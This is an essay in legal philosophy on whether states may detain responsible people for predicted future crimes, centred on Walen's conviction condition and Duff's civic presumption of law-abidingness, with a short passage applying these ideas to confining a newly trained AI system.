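# Prior conviction as a condition for preventive detention, and what it implies for new AI systems

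## Detaining responsible people for what they may do

Preventive detention is confinement meant to stop a person from doing future harm, rather than to punish harm already done. A hard case is whether the state may keep a prisoner locked up after he has served his full sentence for a violent crime. Suppose he is sane. He understands what he does and can control it, which is why a court could hold him responsible for his crime. But the experts who assess him before his release have good grounds for thinking he will probably commit another violent crime.

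Liberal states confine many people for long periods, usually on one of two grounds. In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, the American legal scholar Stephen Morse (2011) calls this body of law "desert/disease jurisprudence". Desert is the blame or punishment a wrongdoer merits. It gives the state a reason to imprison people for crimes they have culpably committed, and it limits each sentence to what the crime merits. "Disease" is shorthand for a lack of responsibility. A state may commit people to an institution against their will when a mental disorder leaves them not responsible for the danger they pose.

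Both kinds of confinement prevent crime, since people who are confined have fewer chances to hurt anyone outside. But Morse (1999) pointed out in *Neither Desert nor Disease* that neither ground covers confining "on purely preventive grounds a responsible agent who has done no wrong". A prisoner at the end of his sentence has done wrong, but he is in much the same position, because he has already served the punishment he deserved and the disease ground never applied to him.

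In *Responsibility and Control* (2005), the law professor Michael Corrado drew the traditional scheme as a grid based on whether a person can appreciate the consequences of their actions and whether they can control those actions. Someone who can do both is responsible, and the state may punish but not detain them. If a person lacks one or both of these abilities, the state may detain but not punish them. The scheme has no category for a person whom the state may first punish in full and then detain.

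A legislature could try to stretch the categories of desert and disease. It might lengthen sentences for dangerous offenders and call the extra years deserved, but Morse concludes that such schemes cannot fit the retributive theories on which the desert ground rests. A risk of future crime is no part of what the past crime merits. Or the legislature might classify the tendency to reoffend as a disorder. Morse regards the American laws that do this for sexual offenders as punishment under another name. He concludes that states should keep to genuine desert and genuine disease, and admits that this will make the public somewhat less safe.

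### What counts as preventive detention

Writers use the term "preventive detention" in different senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. Here it has a meaning close to the one in Corrado's *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey* (1996). The state holds sane people because they are dangerous in a general way, although they do not at present intend any crime and any crimes they go on to commit will be voluntary.

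Detaining responsible people for what they may do differs from punishment, which responds to a past crime and is set according to that crime. Civil commitment is for people who, because of a mental disorder, are not responsible for the danger they pose. Quarantine separates people who carry, or may carry, an infection, and the danger they pose need not involve any choice to do wrong. Pre-trial detention holds an accused person for the limited time before a trial, either to make sure they appear or to protect the public.

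Corrado distinguishes preventive detention from "punitive restraint," such as when police seize a man as he raises a knife. The police are also preventing a crime, and they don't need to wait until he has finished, but the man is already trying to do harm and is to blame for trying.

Thomas Douglas, in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, uses "preventive detention" more narrowly, for the detention of offenders whose punishment has already reached its justified limit. This is called post-sentence detention when it follows the sentence, but Douglas notes that it can also happen within one. Suppose a court sentences someone to ten years, when punishment can justify at most five, and makes release after the fifth year depend on a risk assessment. Any time served beyond five years is then preventive detention, even though it is formally part of the sentence. The wider sense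 is still more useful here, because the narrow one excludes people with no criminal record, and whether a record should matter is the point in dispute.

### Why the familiar principles do not settle it

Corrado's central observation is that preventive detention is not punishment, so the familiar maxim that nobody should be punished except for a crime does not by itself rule out detaining responsible people for what they may do.

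The United States Supreme Court relied on this gap in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), when it upheld a statute that let judges refuse bail, solely on grounds of dangerousness, to people accused of serious crimes. The defendants argued that this punished people who were legally innocent. The Court replied that Congress had intended the detention as "regulation", not punishment, so the constitutional limits on punishment did not apply. The statute covered only people already facing serious charges, but Corrado found nothing in the Court's reasoning that required this limit. If protecting the public means weighing safety against liberty, a grave enough danger should also justify detaining someone who faces no charge.

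Five years later the Court heard the case of such a person, Terry Foucha. He had been found not guilty of burglary and a firearms offence by reason of insanity, and Louisiana had sent him to a mental hospital. He recovered. The doctors agreed that he was no longer insane but would not certify that he was no longer dangerous, so Louisiana kept him. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) the Court struck down the law that allowed this, on the ground that a state may not punish a man it has not convicted. Anyone uneasy about *Salerno* will welcome the result, but as Corrado says, the two decisions are hard to reconcile. Louisiana was not trying to punish Foucha, just as Congress had not been trying to punish people awaiting trial. The Court did not overrule *Salerno*, and Justice Thomas complained in dissent that the majority had never explained precisely what was wrong with Louisiana's scheme.

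Moral theory does not supply an easy answer either. A utilitarian might say that the state should detain dangerous people whenever this does more good than the alternatives. Corrado argues that such a power would defeat every limit on punishment, because a state that could not punish an innocent man could detain him instead, for as long as it was useful. At the other extreme, a rule that the state may detain people only for past crimes would forbid quarantine and civil commitment, which nearly everyone accepts in some circumstances. A defender of the prisoner's release therefore needs a principle that allows those practices but still protects him, and the slogan about punishment does not provide one.

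One objection to detaining people for what they may do is that forecasts are often wrong. Corrado reported in 1996 that detention based on the best methods of the time would lock up at least one person who would never offend for every person who would. This objection is serious, but it weakens as forecasts improve, and some officials think they already have. By 1996, the Supreme Court of Washington State had quoted with approval a figure of eighty per cent for predictions of repeat sexual offending. The high standard of proof in criminal trials does not automatically carry over to preventive detention. Corrado imagines ten people, six of whom will commit murder if released, though nobody can tell which six. Holding all ten takes away the liberty of four people who would have killed nobody, while releasing all ten leads to six deaths. Anyone who still thinks it wrong to hold the ten needs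 an objection that does not depend on the error rate.

Some people draw the opposite lesson from good forecasts. If experts could know for certain that the prisoner will attack someone, then surely he cannot help it; and if he cannot help it, he is not responsible, and belongs on the disease side of the scheme after all. Corrado reports that this argument came up every time he opened a classroom discussion of the subject. He thinks it trades on an ambiguity in "cannot". It cannot be the case both that a prediction of an attack is true and that no attack takes place. This is a point about how the prediction and the event fit together:

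necessarily (if the prediction is true, he attacks).

The argument needs something much stronger:

if the prediction is true, then necessarily he attacks.

Even if we can predict that a person will commit a crime, he may be perfectly able to hold back, and if he did, the prediction would have been false. Corrado gives the example of a parent who has sworn not to answer the telephone for an hour, and who then hears that their child has been in an accident and that the hospital is about to call. Everyone can predict that the parent will answer without concluding that the parent has lost the ability not to. Some responsible people can be predictably dangerous in the same way, so there is a real gap between detaining people because they deserve it and detaining them because they are ill.

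According to *The Preventive State*, Law & Liberty's review of his book *Presumed Dangerous*, Corrado later reduced the problem of post-sentence detention to three statements: justice limits punishment to what the offender deserves, post-sentence detention is permissible, and post-sentence detention is punishment. Each has some appeal, but they cannot all be true, because if the extra detention is punishment, it exceeds what the offender deserves and justice forbids it. Morse in effect rejects the second statement, and American courts that approve the detention of sexual offenders as a civil measure reject the third. A more exact account of what a prisoner has when he is free, and what he might lose, helps show what other positions are available.

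### Claims and immunities

The vocabulary for this comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American legal theorist who noticed that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. Two of these matter here, and the first is a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry defines the term as follows: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B owes A a duty to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes her a duty to pay them. The duty can also be not to do something, as with a child's claim against abuse.

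An immunity concerns who can change people's claims and duties. Hohfeld called the ability to change them a "power". A captain, for example, has the power to give a sailor a new duty by ordering him to scrub the deck. B has an immunity against A when A lacks the power to change B's legal or moral position. The Encyclopedia's example is religious freedom in the United States, where Congress cannot impose on citizens a duty to kneel daily before a cross. An attempt to do so would be wrong, but it would also fail, because Congress has no power under the Constitution to create that duty.

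A sane adult who has broken no law has a claim that the state not lock her up. She also has an immunity to preventive detention, which means that the state cannot cancel this claim and confine her for long just by finding that she is dangerous. Like most immunities, this one has limits, since a court can still convict her of a crime and send her to prison.

A person can lose this immunity without being detained. In Hohfeld's terms, the opposite of an immunity is a liability, which means exposure to someone else's power. Eligibility for jury service is one example. A person on the jury roll has no duty to attend court unless officials summon her, and they may never do so.

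Suppose a court sends a man to prison for ten years and also takes away his immunity for fifteen, counted from the same day. When he is released, his claim to liberty is intact. But for the next five years the state can cancel that claim and detain him if it shows, by whatever procedure the law lays down, that he is dangerous. It has no such power over his neighbours. If the state never uses this power, he will have lost the immunity without spending a day in preventive detention. What he did is the reason for removing the immunity, but detaining him requires a different reason, based on what he may do next.

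### The conviction condition

The idea of a protection that an offender can lose for a time comes from Alec Walen's *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011), which argues that a person who commits a serious crime can lose the standing of someone whom the state must presume to be law-abiding. Walen's *Unified Theory of Detention, With Application to Preventive Detention for Suspected Terrorists*, published the same year, states the restriction as a general principle. The state may lock up the people whom the principle covers for long periods "only if they have committed a crime" that merits either a long prison term or the loss of their protection against such confinement.

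That principle is stated in terms of committing a crime, not being convicted of one. But Walen's account of the lost immunity concerns people convicted of a very serious crime or a string of serious crimes, and without the requirement of a conviction, a state could bypass the trial by acting on its own belief that someone was guilty. The conviction condition is therefore the rule that no accountable agent may be put in long-term preventive detention without a prior conviction for serious crime.

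The words "only if" make a prior conviction necessary for preventive detention, but not sufficient. If a woman convicted of armed robbery now poses no particular threat, her record alone is no reason to detain her again. A man who has never committed a crime keeps his immunity, even if every expert thinks he is dangerous. Even when someone has a conviction and is dangerous, the crime must be serious enough for the offender to lose the immunity, and the period of the loss must not have run out. The state must meet this condition before it can argue for detention on the basis of danger. The condition is easily misread as a licence to detain ex-prisoners, which critics of preventive detention would be right to oppose.

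Walen's principle also protects only accountable people who can control whether their dealings with others do harm. People are accountable if they can understand and respond to reasons, and if the law can in practice police them and make them answer for what they do. The principle does not stop a state from holding prisoners of war. Walen thinks a state may detain them because, once free, they would be under no authority able to prevent their use of force or hold them to account for it. He allows the long detention of suspected terrorists only where the same reasoning applies, and not merely because their captors think them more dangerous than other people accused of similar crimes.

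Walen was writing about human beings, so applying his principle to artificial intelligence is an inference. A newly trained AI system is a hard case because its developers may have strong evidence from testing that it would do serious harm if released, but it has no past and so has committed no crime. If it is not a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, then confining it wrongs nobody. If it is a moral patient and also an accountable agent, the conviction condition protects it more than it protects a prisoner at the end of his sentence, because the system has no conviction. The state would have to leave it at liberty until it had committed a serious crime and been convicted. If it is a moral patient but not an accountable agent, the condition does not protect it, and confining it needs some other justification. The developers may have to decide whether to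 confine the system before anyone knows which of these is true, and waiting for a first crime could be much more dangerous with a capable AI system than with one man leaving prison.

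## The presumption that people will obey the law

An immunity to preventive detention needs a justification, especially when the state has good evidence that the protected person is dangerous. Walen justifies it with a presumption that a responsible adult will obey the law, which the state must maintain whatever the statistics suggest about people like him. Officials who must presume this cannot lock him up on the ground that he will commit crimes. An offender who loses the presumption, and with it the immunity, is still a responsible person, and the state can still prosecute him for any later crime.

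The presumption that people will obey the law and the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial protect people from different things, although they sound much alike and some writers treat them as two forms of one idea.

### Past crimes and future crimes

At a trial, the judge or jury must presume that the defendant did not commit the crime charged. This protects him from conviction and punishment until the prosecution proves his guilt to the required standard. The presumption concerns only an alleged past event, such as a burglary on a certain night, and not what the defendant will do in the future. A state could therefore respect the presumption, acquit him of the burglary, and then detain him because it considers him likely to commit burglary in the future.

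The philosopher Antony Duff (2013), in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, argues that there are several presumptions of innocence, which different people make and which give way for different reasons. Before any trial, for example, prosecutors must presume that a citizen is innocent until they have enough evidence to amount to a case to answer, which allows them to put him on trial but does not establish his guilt. Duff also describes a wider civic presumption of innocence, which citizens owe one another and the state owes them all. It covers the future as well as the past, so officials must treat a citizen as innocent of crimes that he has not yet had the chance to commit. Duff thinks it would be odd to insist that a responsible person is innocent of particular past crimes and then treat him as very likely to offend. This argument is weak on its own because a man can be innocent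 of every past charge and still be dangerous, so the civic presumption needs further support.

The presumption restricts how people treat one another, but not what they believe. A man may believe that his neighbour is a thief, end their friendship and stop doing business with him without violating it. He does violate it if he paints accusations on the neighbour's house or keeps him out of public places, as does an official who treats the neighbour as a criminal. The presumption is therefore not open to the objection that nobody can have a duty to believe something against the evidence. A psychologist may conclude, perhaps soundly, that a sane man with no criminal record will probably attack someone, but the presumption forbids the state to detain the man because of that conclusion.

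The presumption that people will obey the law is a rule about where the state must start, so figures showing that most people with a certain profile go on to commit crimes do not refute it. The trial presumption of innocence works in the same way. As Duff explains in *Presumptions Broad and Narrow* (2013), it is the position from which the court has to start, even though the evidence would not usually justify assuming it. The word "presumption" can mislead because in law it often means a conclusion that a court may or must draw once someone has proved certain facts, such as that a person missing for many years is dead.

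Duff compares his civic presumption with a right that Jean Floud and Warren Young described in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981), a citizen's "right to be presumed free of harmful intentions". This wording may be too narrow, because preventive detention in Corrado's sense is for people who currently intend no crime. A state could concede that a man has no harmful intentions today and still want to hold him because it expects him to form some later. The right would protect him only if it also covered future intentions.

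### Modest trust

Duff ties the civic presumption to a modest kind of trust, which he considers basic to citizenship in a well-functioning republic. In ordinary life, this trust means that people do not usually cross the road to avoid a stranger or assume that someone who approaches them is hostile. If Duff asks a passer-by for directions and the man produces a weapon, Duff will feel insulted. The man cannot know that Duff is trustworthy, but he has assumed the opposite when nothing in Duff's conduct suggested it.

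This trust is compatible with locked doors and burglar alarms. Criminal penalties are harder to reconcile with it, since a community that threatens people with prison evidently does not rely on their goodness. Duff replies that citizens trust each other to be reason-responsive, meaning able to recognise reasons for acting and to guide their conduct by them. Those reasons include both moral reasons not to attack people and the prudential reason that an attack may lead to prison, so someone who obeys the law only out of fear is still responding to reasons. A person whose mental disorder radically impairs his capacity for rational action lacks the responsiveness this trust depends on, and Duff accepts that the state may detain him if he is dangerous. This matches the "disease" ground in Morse's scheme.

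This reasoning has a gap. A person who responds to reasons can obey the law, but the presumption requires the state to treat him as someone who will. Experts may expect a prisoner to attack again even though he is able to hold back. Walen tries to close the gap by contrasting two ways of dealing with a threat. A state can treat people as "potentially dangerous animals", or as free agents, whom it trusts enough to let them move about and holds accountable if they choose crime. On this view, the state should hold an agent to account after he makes a bad choice, and detaining him beforehand takes the choice away from him.

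Duff would again trust offenders to obey the law once they have served their sentences, but admits that the facts often do not support this trust and that it requires everyone to accept some risk of becoming a victim.

Some kinds of trust have to be earned. People who deal with a banker or a doctor make themselves especially vulnerable, and may ask for assurances first. Drivers must pass a test before driving alone, and doctors must complete long training. Countries that allow but control firearms typically require owners to hold a licence. The state can also withdraw this sort of trust more readily after misconduct. Duff allows all this because the activities are unusually dangerous and a person can lead an ordinary civic life without them. Moving about freely is part of ordinary civic life, and people do not have to qualify for it first.

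### Precautions for everyone and suspicion of one person

States take many precautions that affect people who have never been in trouble, so Duff has to say which of them the civic presumption forbids. A lock or a burglar alarm normally hinders only someone who is already attempting a crime, but airport security also burdens travellers who have no thought of crime. Duff finds such checks acceptable if they are not unduly burdensome and apply to everyone who flies. Searching every passenger reflects the general truth that some passenger might be dangerous, without singling anyone out. Searching only members of certain groups is harder to justify, because officials then need appropriate criteria for choosing whom to search, and a statistically higher likelihood of being dangerous is not enough.

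Both conditions are necessary. A curfew on the whole population would treat everyone alike, but the burden would be excessive. A legislature can also write a rule that applies to everyone but is meant to find the particular people whom the state distrusts, for instance by ordering the detention of anyone who scores above a certain figure on a risk assessment. Duff's demand for appropriate criteria is meant for cases like this. He gives no complete test of which criteria are appropriate, but he writes that citizens are entitled to trust until they show by their own conduct that it is unwarranted, and a risk score based on a man's age and neighbourhood does not measure his conduct.

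Duff applies the same distinction to bail. A defendant awaiting trial is no longer in quite the same position as other citizens, because there is plausible evidence against him. Duff thinks a court may require him to reassure others by pledging money or accepting limits on his movements. But it should require the same of every defendant who faces the same kind of charge, with the sums adjusted to their means. The court should tell him that he must accept the conditions "just because you are a defendant", whatever the judge thinks of him as an individual.

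The court still trusts a defendant on bail to keep to the conditions. If it detains him, it withdraws even that trust, so Duff regards pre-trial detention as an infringement of the presumption. But Duff grants that the law should perhaps allow detention when a court has very strong evidence both that the defendant is guilty and that he will commit similar crimes if released. The state would then owe him compensation, and conditions of detention as unlike penal imprisonment as possible.

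Suspicion of a defendant also ends, with a verdict or a decision to drop the case. For this reason Duff rejects a proposal by the philosopher Larry Laudan to replace the usual two verdicts with four: guilty, probably guilty, probably innocent and innocent. Duff fears that a defendant who failed to establish his probable innocence would become a "continuing suspect", under a suspicion that might never end. A person with no conviction whom the state detained on a forecast of future crime would be worse off still, because there would be no suspected past crime for a trial to clear him of.

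### Whether this is a presumption of innocence

Five scholars replied to Duff in the same issue of the *Netherlands Journal of Legal Philosophy*, and several of them objected to his using the term "presumption of innocence" outside the criminal process. Thomas Weigend worried, as Duff reports it, that this turns a definite rule that can restrain officials into a rhetorical device for expressing preferences. Geert Knigge accused Duff of confusing fact with law. A society may need trust to function well, but it does not follow that anyone has a legal duty to provide it. Duff also took from Magnus Ulväng the objection that a genuine principle has support in legal institutions and helps to explain more specific rules, while Duff's extra presumptions do neither.

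Alwin van Dijk instead proposed an even broader presumption. On his definition, an act interferes with it if it might convey to a reasonable person that he is not presumed innocent. Even a fair conviction then interferes with the presumption, although justifiably. Duff objects that this hides a difference in what the state owes people. In his view, the state owes no apology to a man whose guilt it has duly proved, but it owes an explanation and compensation to someone it detained before trial to stop crimes he might commit.

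Duff conceded a good deal to his critics. He acknowledged that he had not kept legal duties separate from moral ones, and clarified that the civic presumption belongs to political morality. It is a standard for how citizens and officials ought to behave, and whether the law should enforce any part of it is a separate question. He was willing to drop the phrase "presumption of innocence" if it confuses people, since he suspected that nothing of substance depends on it.

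The American legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, is also wary of the phrase. She found theorists applying it to trials, bail, police searches and even what legislatures may make a crime. Courts disagree as well. The United States Supreme Court has held that a judge's failure to instruct the jury on the presumption does not by itself violate the Constitution. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the presumption when senior French police officers told the press, before any trial, that a man was an accomplice to murder.

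Ferzan suspects that these arguments often rest on other assumptions. For preventive detention, she sorts the many uses of the phrase into two claims. One is that a state that detains people through civil proceedings should give them the procedural protections of a criminal trial. The other is that criminal courts should be the first, and perhaps the only, courts to decide certain questions, above all guilt.

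The presumption of law-abidingness is separate from both claims. Suppose a state gave a man with no criminal record a full hearing, with a lawyer and a jury, and proved beyond reasonable doubt that he was dangerous. It would have met the demand for careful procedure, and it would not have taken over the work of the criminal courts, since nobody had accused him of a crime. Yet it would have treated him as someone who will break the law. Ferzan recognises the complaint that such a state fails to trust him as it should, but she classes it as an objection to a particular system's grounds for detention, separate from her discussion of the presumption of innocence.

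The critics therefore seem to be right that the protection should not be called a presumption of innocence. The name lends it the authority of a rule that nearly every legal system accepts, but that rule does not settle whether a state may detain people for what they might do. The protection may still be justified under another name. Weigend appeals instead to civil liberties and fundamental freedoms, and Duff suspects that these amount to much the same thing. But states can usually restrict a liberty for a weighty enough reason, and public safety is a weighty reason. A defender of the protection has to explain why strong evidence of danger is not weighty enough.

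### What the presumption rests on

The presumption that people will obey the law could rest on respect for autonomous agency, membership of a political community, or the usefulness of mutual trust. Who is entitled to the presumption, and whether they have to earn it, depends on which of these grounds it rests on.

Walen argues that the state owes the presumption to autonomous and accountable people because it would otherwise fail to respect their capacity to choose. Someone who turned eighteen yesterday holds it as fully as a pensioner who has kept the law for fifty years, because people do not earn it by behaving well. Walen writes of what a state owes its "citizens", but the argument applies equally to tourists, who have the same capacity to choose. It will not persuade people who think that a state can respect a person's capacity to choose and still restrain that person to protect others.

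Walen (2026) devotes a chapter of *Punishment, Penalty, and Incapacitation* to the presumption. The chapter follows one on rights in a liberal state that respects dignity and comes before any discussion of criminal law, so he treats the presumption as part of the moral background to the law of detention and punishment. He recognises four justifications for restricting a particular person's liberty: deserved punishment, forfeiture of rights, an enforceable duty to restrict oneself, and lack of accountability. His list does not include a prediction that a responsible person will commit a crime.

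Duff argues that citizens owe each other civic trust as part of recognising one another as fellow citizens. They are presumed law-abiding from the outset, without having to earn it, though they can put the presumption in doubt by what they do. Duff also thinks that only people who respond to reasons can be trusted in this way. Foreigners fit less easily into this account. Duff says the same presumption must protect them, and explains their position by describing them as guests. That seems a thinner basis, because a host may choose whom to invite, and it leaves the standing of other newcomers, including artificial ones, unclear. Duff also accepts that he is describing people lucky enough to live in functioning polities where such trust is possible.

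Mutual trust is useful as well. People are better off if they can walk down a street without treating every stranger as a threat, and Duff remarks that a legal system could not survive unless most people kept the law without having to be deterred. Knigge took the claim that society needs trust as a sociological one, but Duff insists that he is making a moral claim. He has good reason to, because if the presumption rested on usefulness, the state should extend it only to those it is useful to trust. That would be nearly everybody, and most would not have to earn it, because checking everyone's character would be expensive and would damage the trust itself. But the few identified as dangerous by reliable evidence would have to earn it, since detaining them may do more good than trusting them.

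A utilitarian can answer that officials would abuse a power to detain such people, and that people in no danger of detention would come to fear it too. This is a good argument for a firm rule under present conditions, but like the objection from mistaken forecasts, it would weaken if forecasts became accurate and officials became more reliable. Anyone who wants the immunity to hold even when a forecast is accurate has to base it on agency or membership.

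## The argument that serious offenders lose the presumption

Walen bases the presumption of law-abidingness on agency, which makes it hard to see how anyone could lose it. A murderer can understand reasons and decide what to do as well after the crime as before. If that capacity entitles people to the presumption, and they do not have to earn it by behaving well, the murderer seems as entitled to it as anyone else.

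Walen's answer is that a person can keep the capacity and still stop deserving one of the benefits that normally come with it. Nobody has to earn the right to liberty either, yet most people accept that a murderer can lose it for some years. Walen argues that an offender can forfeit the presumption in the same way, and that a just punishment could include this loss just as it can include imprisonment. The argument has four premises:

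1. The state must presume that an autonomous and accountable person will obey the law.
2. A person's immunity to preventive detention rests on this presumption.
3. Someone who commits a very serious crime, or a string of serious crimes, shows so much disrespect for the law that for some time afterwards he no longer deserves the presumption.
4. Losing the presumption, and the immunity with it, is a fitting punishment for such crimes.

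If all four are true, a court may remove an offender's immunity for a limited period as part of the sentence. If the prison term ends before that period does, the state may hold him preventively for the remainder, provided he is dangerous.

Walen's claim that the immunity rests on the presumption must mean that the presumption is the only thing protecting a responsible adult from long preventive detention. If something else also protects him, officials may still have no right to detain him once the presumption is gone, just as a statute may protect a tenant from eviction after his lease has run out. Walen seems to accept this, since he writes that an offender who loses the presumption has lost "the moral basis" for claiming the respect behind the immunity. Morse would disagree that the presumption is the only protection. He thinks the state may confine a responsible person only for as long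 as that person deserves, which would protect a murderer at the end of his sentence whatever officials may presume about him.

Walen's premise about disrespect concerns what the offender deserves for his crime, not how likely he is to commit another. Serious offenders often reoffend, so a serious crime is some reason to expect another. But if that were Walen's reason, a high risk score should remove the presumption too, and he holds that the state must maintain the presumption regardless of the statistics. Suppose a man murders his business partner for money, and the experts are confident that he will never kill again. He may still lose the presumption, although the state would have no reason to detain him after his sentence. A habitual shoplifter may be almost certain to steal again, but he keeps the presumption because his crimes are not serious.

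Disrespect for the law is not enough to lose the presumption unless the crime is also serious. A protester who blocks the same road every week openly disrespects the law, but nobody would call the offence very serious. A terrible result also seems insufficient without disrespect. A driver whose moment of carelessness kills a family may have great respect for the law. If disrespect is what makes losing the presumption fitting, the crimes that qualify should be grave and either deliberate or at least reckless.

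Walen's 2011 article treats the loss of the presumption as part of the offender's punishment, but in the 2026 book Walen places it under incapacitation and calls it a forfeiture.

### Whom the principle protects

The lost status view belongs to a wider theory of detention. Walen (2011), in *A Unified Theory of Detention*, calls this theory the Autonomy Respecting Model. Its central principle protects people who meet two conditions:

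- the authorities can adequately police them and hold them accountable for their choices "as normal autonomous agents";
- they can control whether their dealings with other people will be impermissibly harmful.

The state may detain responsible people long-term only if they have committed a crime for which a fitting punishment is either long-term imprisonment or the loss of the right not to be detained long-term. Ordinary prison sentences are the first kind of punishment. The lost status view explains how losing a right could also be a punishment, and therefore how a state that respects autonomy could detain a responsible person because they are dangerous.

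The two conditions distinguish preventive detention from quarantine and civil commitment, which most people already accept. The principle does not forbid quarantine, because someone with a dangerous infection may be sane, conscientious and easy for the police to find, but cannot control whether people nearby catch it. The principle also does not forbid civil commitment, because a person whose mental disorder destroys the ability to respond to reasons is not a normal autonomous agent.

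The requirement of adequate policing is unusual because a person can fail to meet it without any defect in his mind or body. A prisoner of war is rational, but he falls outside the principle because no police force could reach him once he was back with his army. Whether the principle protects someone can therefore depend on where he would be if he were free. It protects a suspected terrorist in a well-policed city, but might not protect him in a region that no government controls.

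How much the principle protects people depends heavily on what "adequately" means. No police force prevents every crime, and if adequate policing meant that a suspect could never harm anyone, the principle would protect nobody. A government could also exaggerate the weakness of its police to detain people it finds troublesome. Walen would not let captors detain terrorist suspects for their dangerousness alone, but this only partly guards against such abuse.

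Walen sets the threshold for "long-term" detention at six months. He thinks the state may justify shorter detention, such as arrest or brief detention before a trial, by weighing its benefits and drawbacks. He rejects that justification for longer detention because he thinks detaining someone that long negates their liberty rather than merely limiting it.

### Ten years in prison and eighteen without the immunity

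Suppose a court convicts a man of a string of armed robberies. It sends him to prison for ten years and removes his immunity from preventive detention for eighteen, with both periods starting on the same day. This example follows the structure Walen proposes, with invented figures.

| Years after sentencing | Immunity | When the state may confine him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Lost | Throughout, as punishment, whether or not he is dangerous |
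| 11 to 18 | Lost | Only while it shows that he is dangerous |
| 19 onwards | Restored | Only on the grounds that apply to everyone else |

At the end of the tenth year, the state must release him unless it can show that he is dangerous. Suppose it shows this and detains him until the thirteenth year, when the evidence no longer supports detention and it releases him. In the fifteenth year he starts meeting his old accomplices again, and the state gathers convincing evidence that he will probably commit another robbery. It may detain him again, although he has committed no new crime. It could not detain a neighbour who had never committed a serious crime but met the same people and seemed just as likely to rob someone.

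At the end of the eighteenth year the state must release him even if every expert expects him to rob again. The length of the period depends on how serious his crimes were, not on how long he stays dangerous, and eighteen years is the most he can lose for them. An official who cares only about safety will find this arbitrary, since the man is no less dangerous the next morning. Offenders will seldom recover the immunity just as they stop being dangerous, because some will have become harmless long before and others will still be dangerous.

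Walen's arrangement resembles an ordinary sentence of eighteen years with a chance of parole after ten, and the same man might spend the same years in custody under either. But a court that passes an eighteen-year prison sentence judges that the robberies merit eighteen years of imprisonment, so a parole board that keeps him inside is only declining to shorten a punishment he deserves. Under Walen's arrangement, he deserves ten years of imprisonment and eighteen years without the immunity. After the tenth year, the state can no longer imprison him as punishment and needs a new reason for every further day it holds him.

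### What the offender keeps

The robber loses the presumption that he will obey the law, but if the state accuses him of stealing a car in the sixteenth year, he still has the presumption of innocence at his trial. Walen's argument would not justify taking away his property, marriage or vote, since none of these depends on the presumption he has lost. The loss also gives his neighbours no power over him, so they may not lock him up because they fear him. Only the state can detain him, and only through the procedure that the law lays down.

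An offender who loses the presumption loses far less than one under civil death, an old penalty that ended much of a person's legal existence. In France, which abolished civil death in 1854, the offender's property went to his heirs as if he had died, and the law dissolved his marriage. The penalty removed a person's legal standing as a whole, including parts unrelated to the crime or to any future danger. Walen's argument can justify removing only one protection, and he has to show why that loss fits the crime.

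The German legal theorist Günther Jakobs came closer to Walen's view in a 2004 essay that contrasted a criminal law for citizens with a criminal law for enemies, or *Feindstrafrecht*. The first treats an offender as a person who has broken a rule and has to answer for it, while the second treats him as a danger that the state has to fight. Jakobs thought that someone who gives no adequate assurance of behaving lawfully, such as a committed terrorist, cannot expect the state to treat him fully as a person. Walen and Jakobs both connect a person's status with whether others can rely on him to keep the law. But for Jakobs the lack of assurance itself undermines that status, so someone might lose it before committing any grave crime. Walen argues that only a serious crime can change a person's status, and that the offender stays a full legal person in other respects.

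The phrase *Feindstrafrecht* also has associations with National Socialism. A dissenting opinion in *Ilnseher v. Germany* (reproduced by Lexploria), a European Court of Human Rights case about preventive detention, describes such detention as one of the two main instruments of the Nazi criminal law of the enemy. The other was "defensive detention", which the SA, the SS and the Gestapo imposed without any court or time limit. From 1933, courts could add preventive detention to the prison sentences of "habitual offenders".

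Those courts were adding detention to sentences for crimes, and in Walen's argument a string of crimes is one of the two ways to lose the presumption. Requiring a conviction is therefore not enough to keep a system of preventive detention decent. It also matters how serious the crimes must be, whether the detention has a fixed end, whether the state must keep proving that the person is dangerous, and how the state interprets the crime. The dissent indicates that the German system looked for acts that were symptomatic, as a rash is of an illness. Walen treats the crime as a choice, and argues that the offender loses the presumption because he is responsible for that choice.

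### Sentences that last as long as the risk

If a conviction can make an offender liable to detention for being dangerous, it may seem simpler to base the length of the whole sentence on that danger. The American law professor Christopher Slobogin (2011) defends such a scheme in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, mainly for violent offences and other street crime. After a conviction, experts in reducing reoffending decide the length and form of the sentence, and they review the offender's risk periodically. They must stay within ranges set by the legislature, but these ranges are broad and only very loosely reflect what the offender deserves. Lawyers call this indeterminate sentencing because nobody knows when the sentence is imposed how long it will last.

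Slobogin's scheme would release offenders who change quickly sooner than Walen's would, and could hold those who don't change for longer. Suppose the legislature allows anything from two to twenty-five years for the string of robberies. If the robber is clearly safe by the third year, Slobogin's experts should release him, but Walen would keep him in prison until the tenth because he deserves that much punishment. If he is still dangerous in the twentieth year, the experts may keep him, but Walen would have had to release him at the end of the eighteenth.

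Slobogin objects to systems that punish first and detain afterwards because the punishment may include years in prison that do nothing to reduce risk, and because the later detention singles out autonomous people for special preventive treatment. Walen can accept that some of the robber's ten years make nobody safer, because they are meant to give the robber what he deserves. The second objection is harder for Walen to dismiss. Announcing the loss of the immunity at sentencing gives the offender fair warning, but in the eleventh year officials will still be choosing which released robbers to take back into custody.

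Slobogin also includes safeguards that make his scheme less open-ended than it sounds. The government's proof of risk must be proportionate to the intervention, so long confinement requires stronger proof than a short period of supervision. The government must use the least drastic means that will work, which will often be treatment outside prison. To justify confinement, it may rely only on statistical estimates of risk or, where there are none, on the person's past antisocial conduct. The offender may answer with a clinician's assessment of him as an individual, even if such assessments are less reliable. He must have a say in each periodic review, and the executive cannot make the decision alone. Outside the criminal justice system, the state may detain only people whom even the prospect of serious punishment is unlikely to deter.

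Slobogin also rejects preventive detention based on a forecast alone. He imagines a psychopath in a gang committed to defending its territory, and accepts that experts might be highly certain the man will be violent. Even then, he argues, the state must wait until the man commits a crime or does something that makes one imminent. Slobogin calls this the principle of legality. It limits officials' discretion and protects autonomy, because people cannot change their age or sex and may find it very hard to escape poverty or unemployment. If the state could detain people on such grounds, even the law-abiding would feel pressure to avoid innocent situations associated with higher risk.

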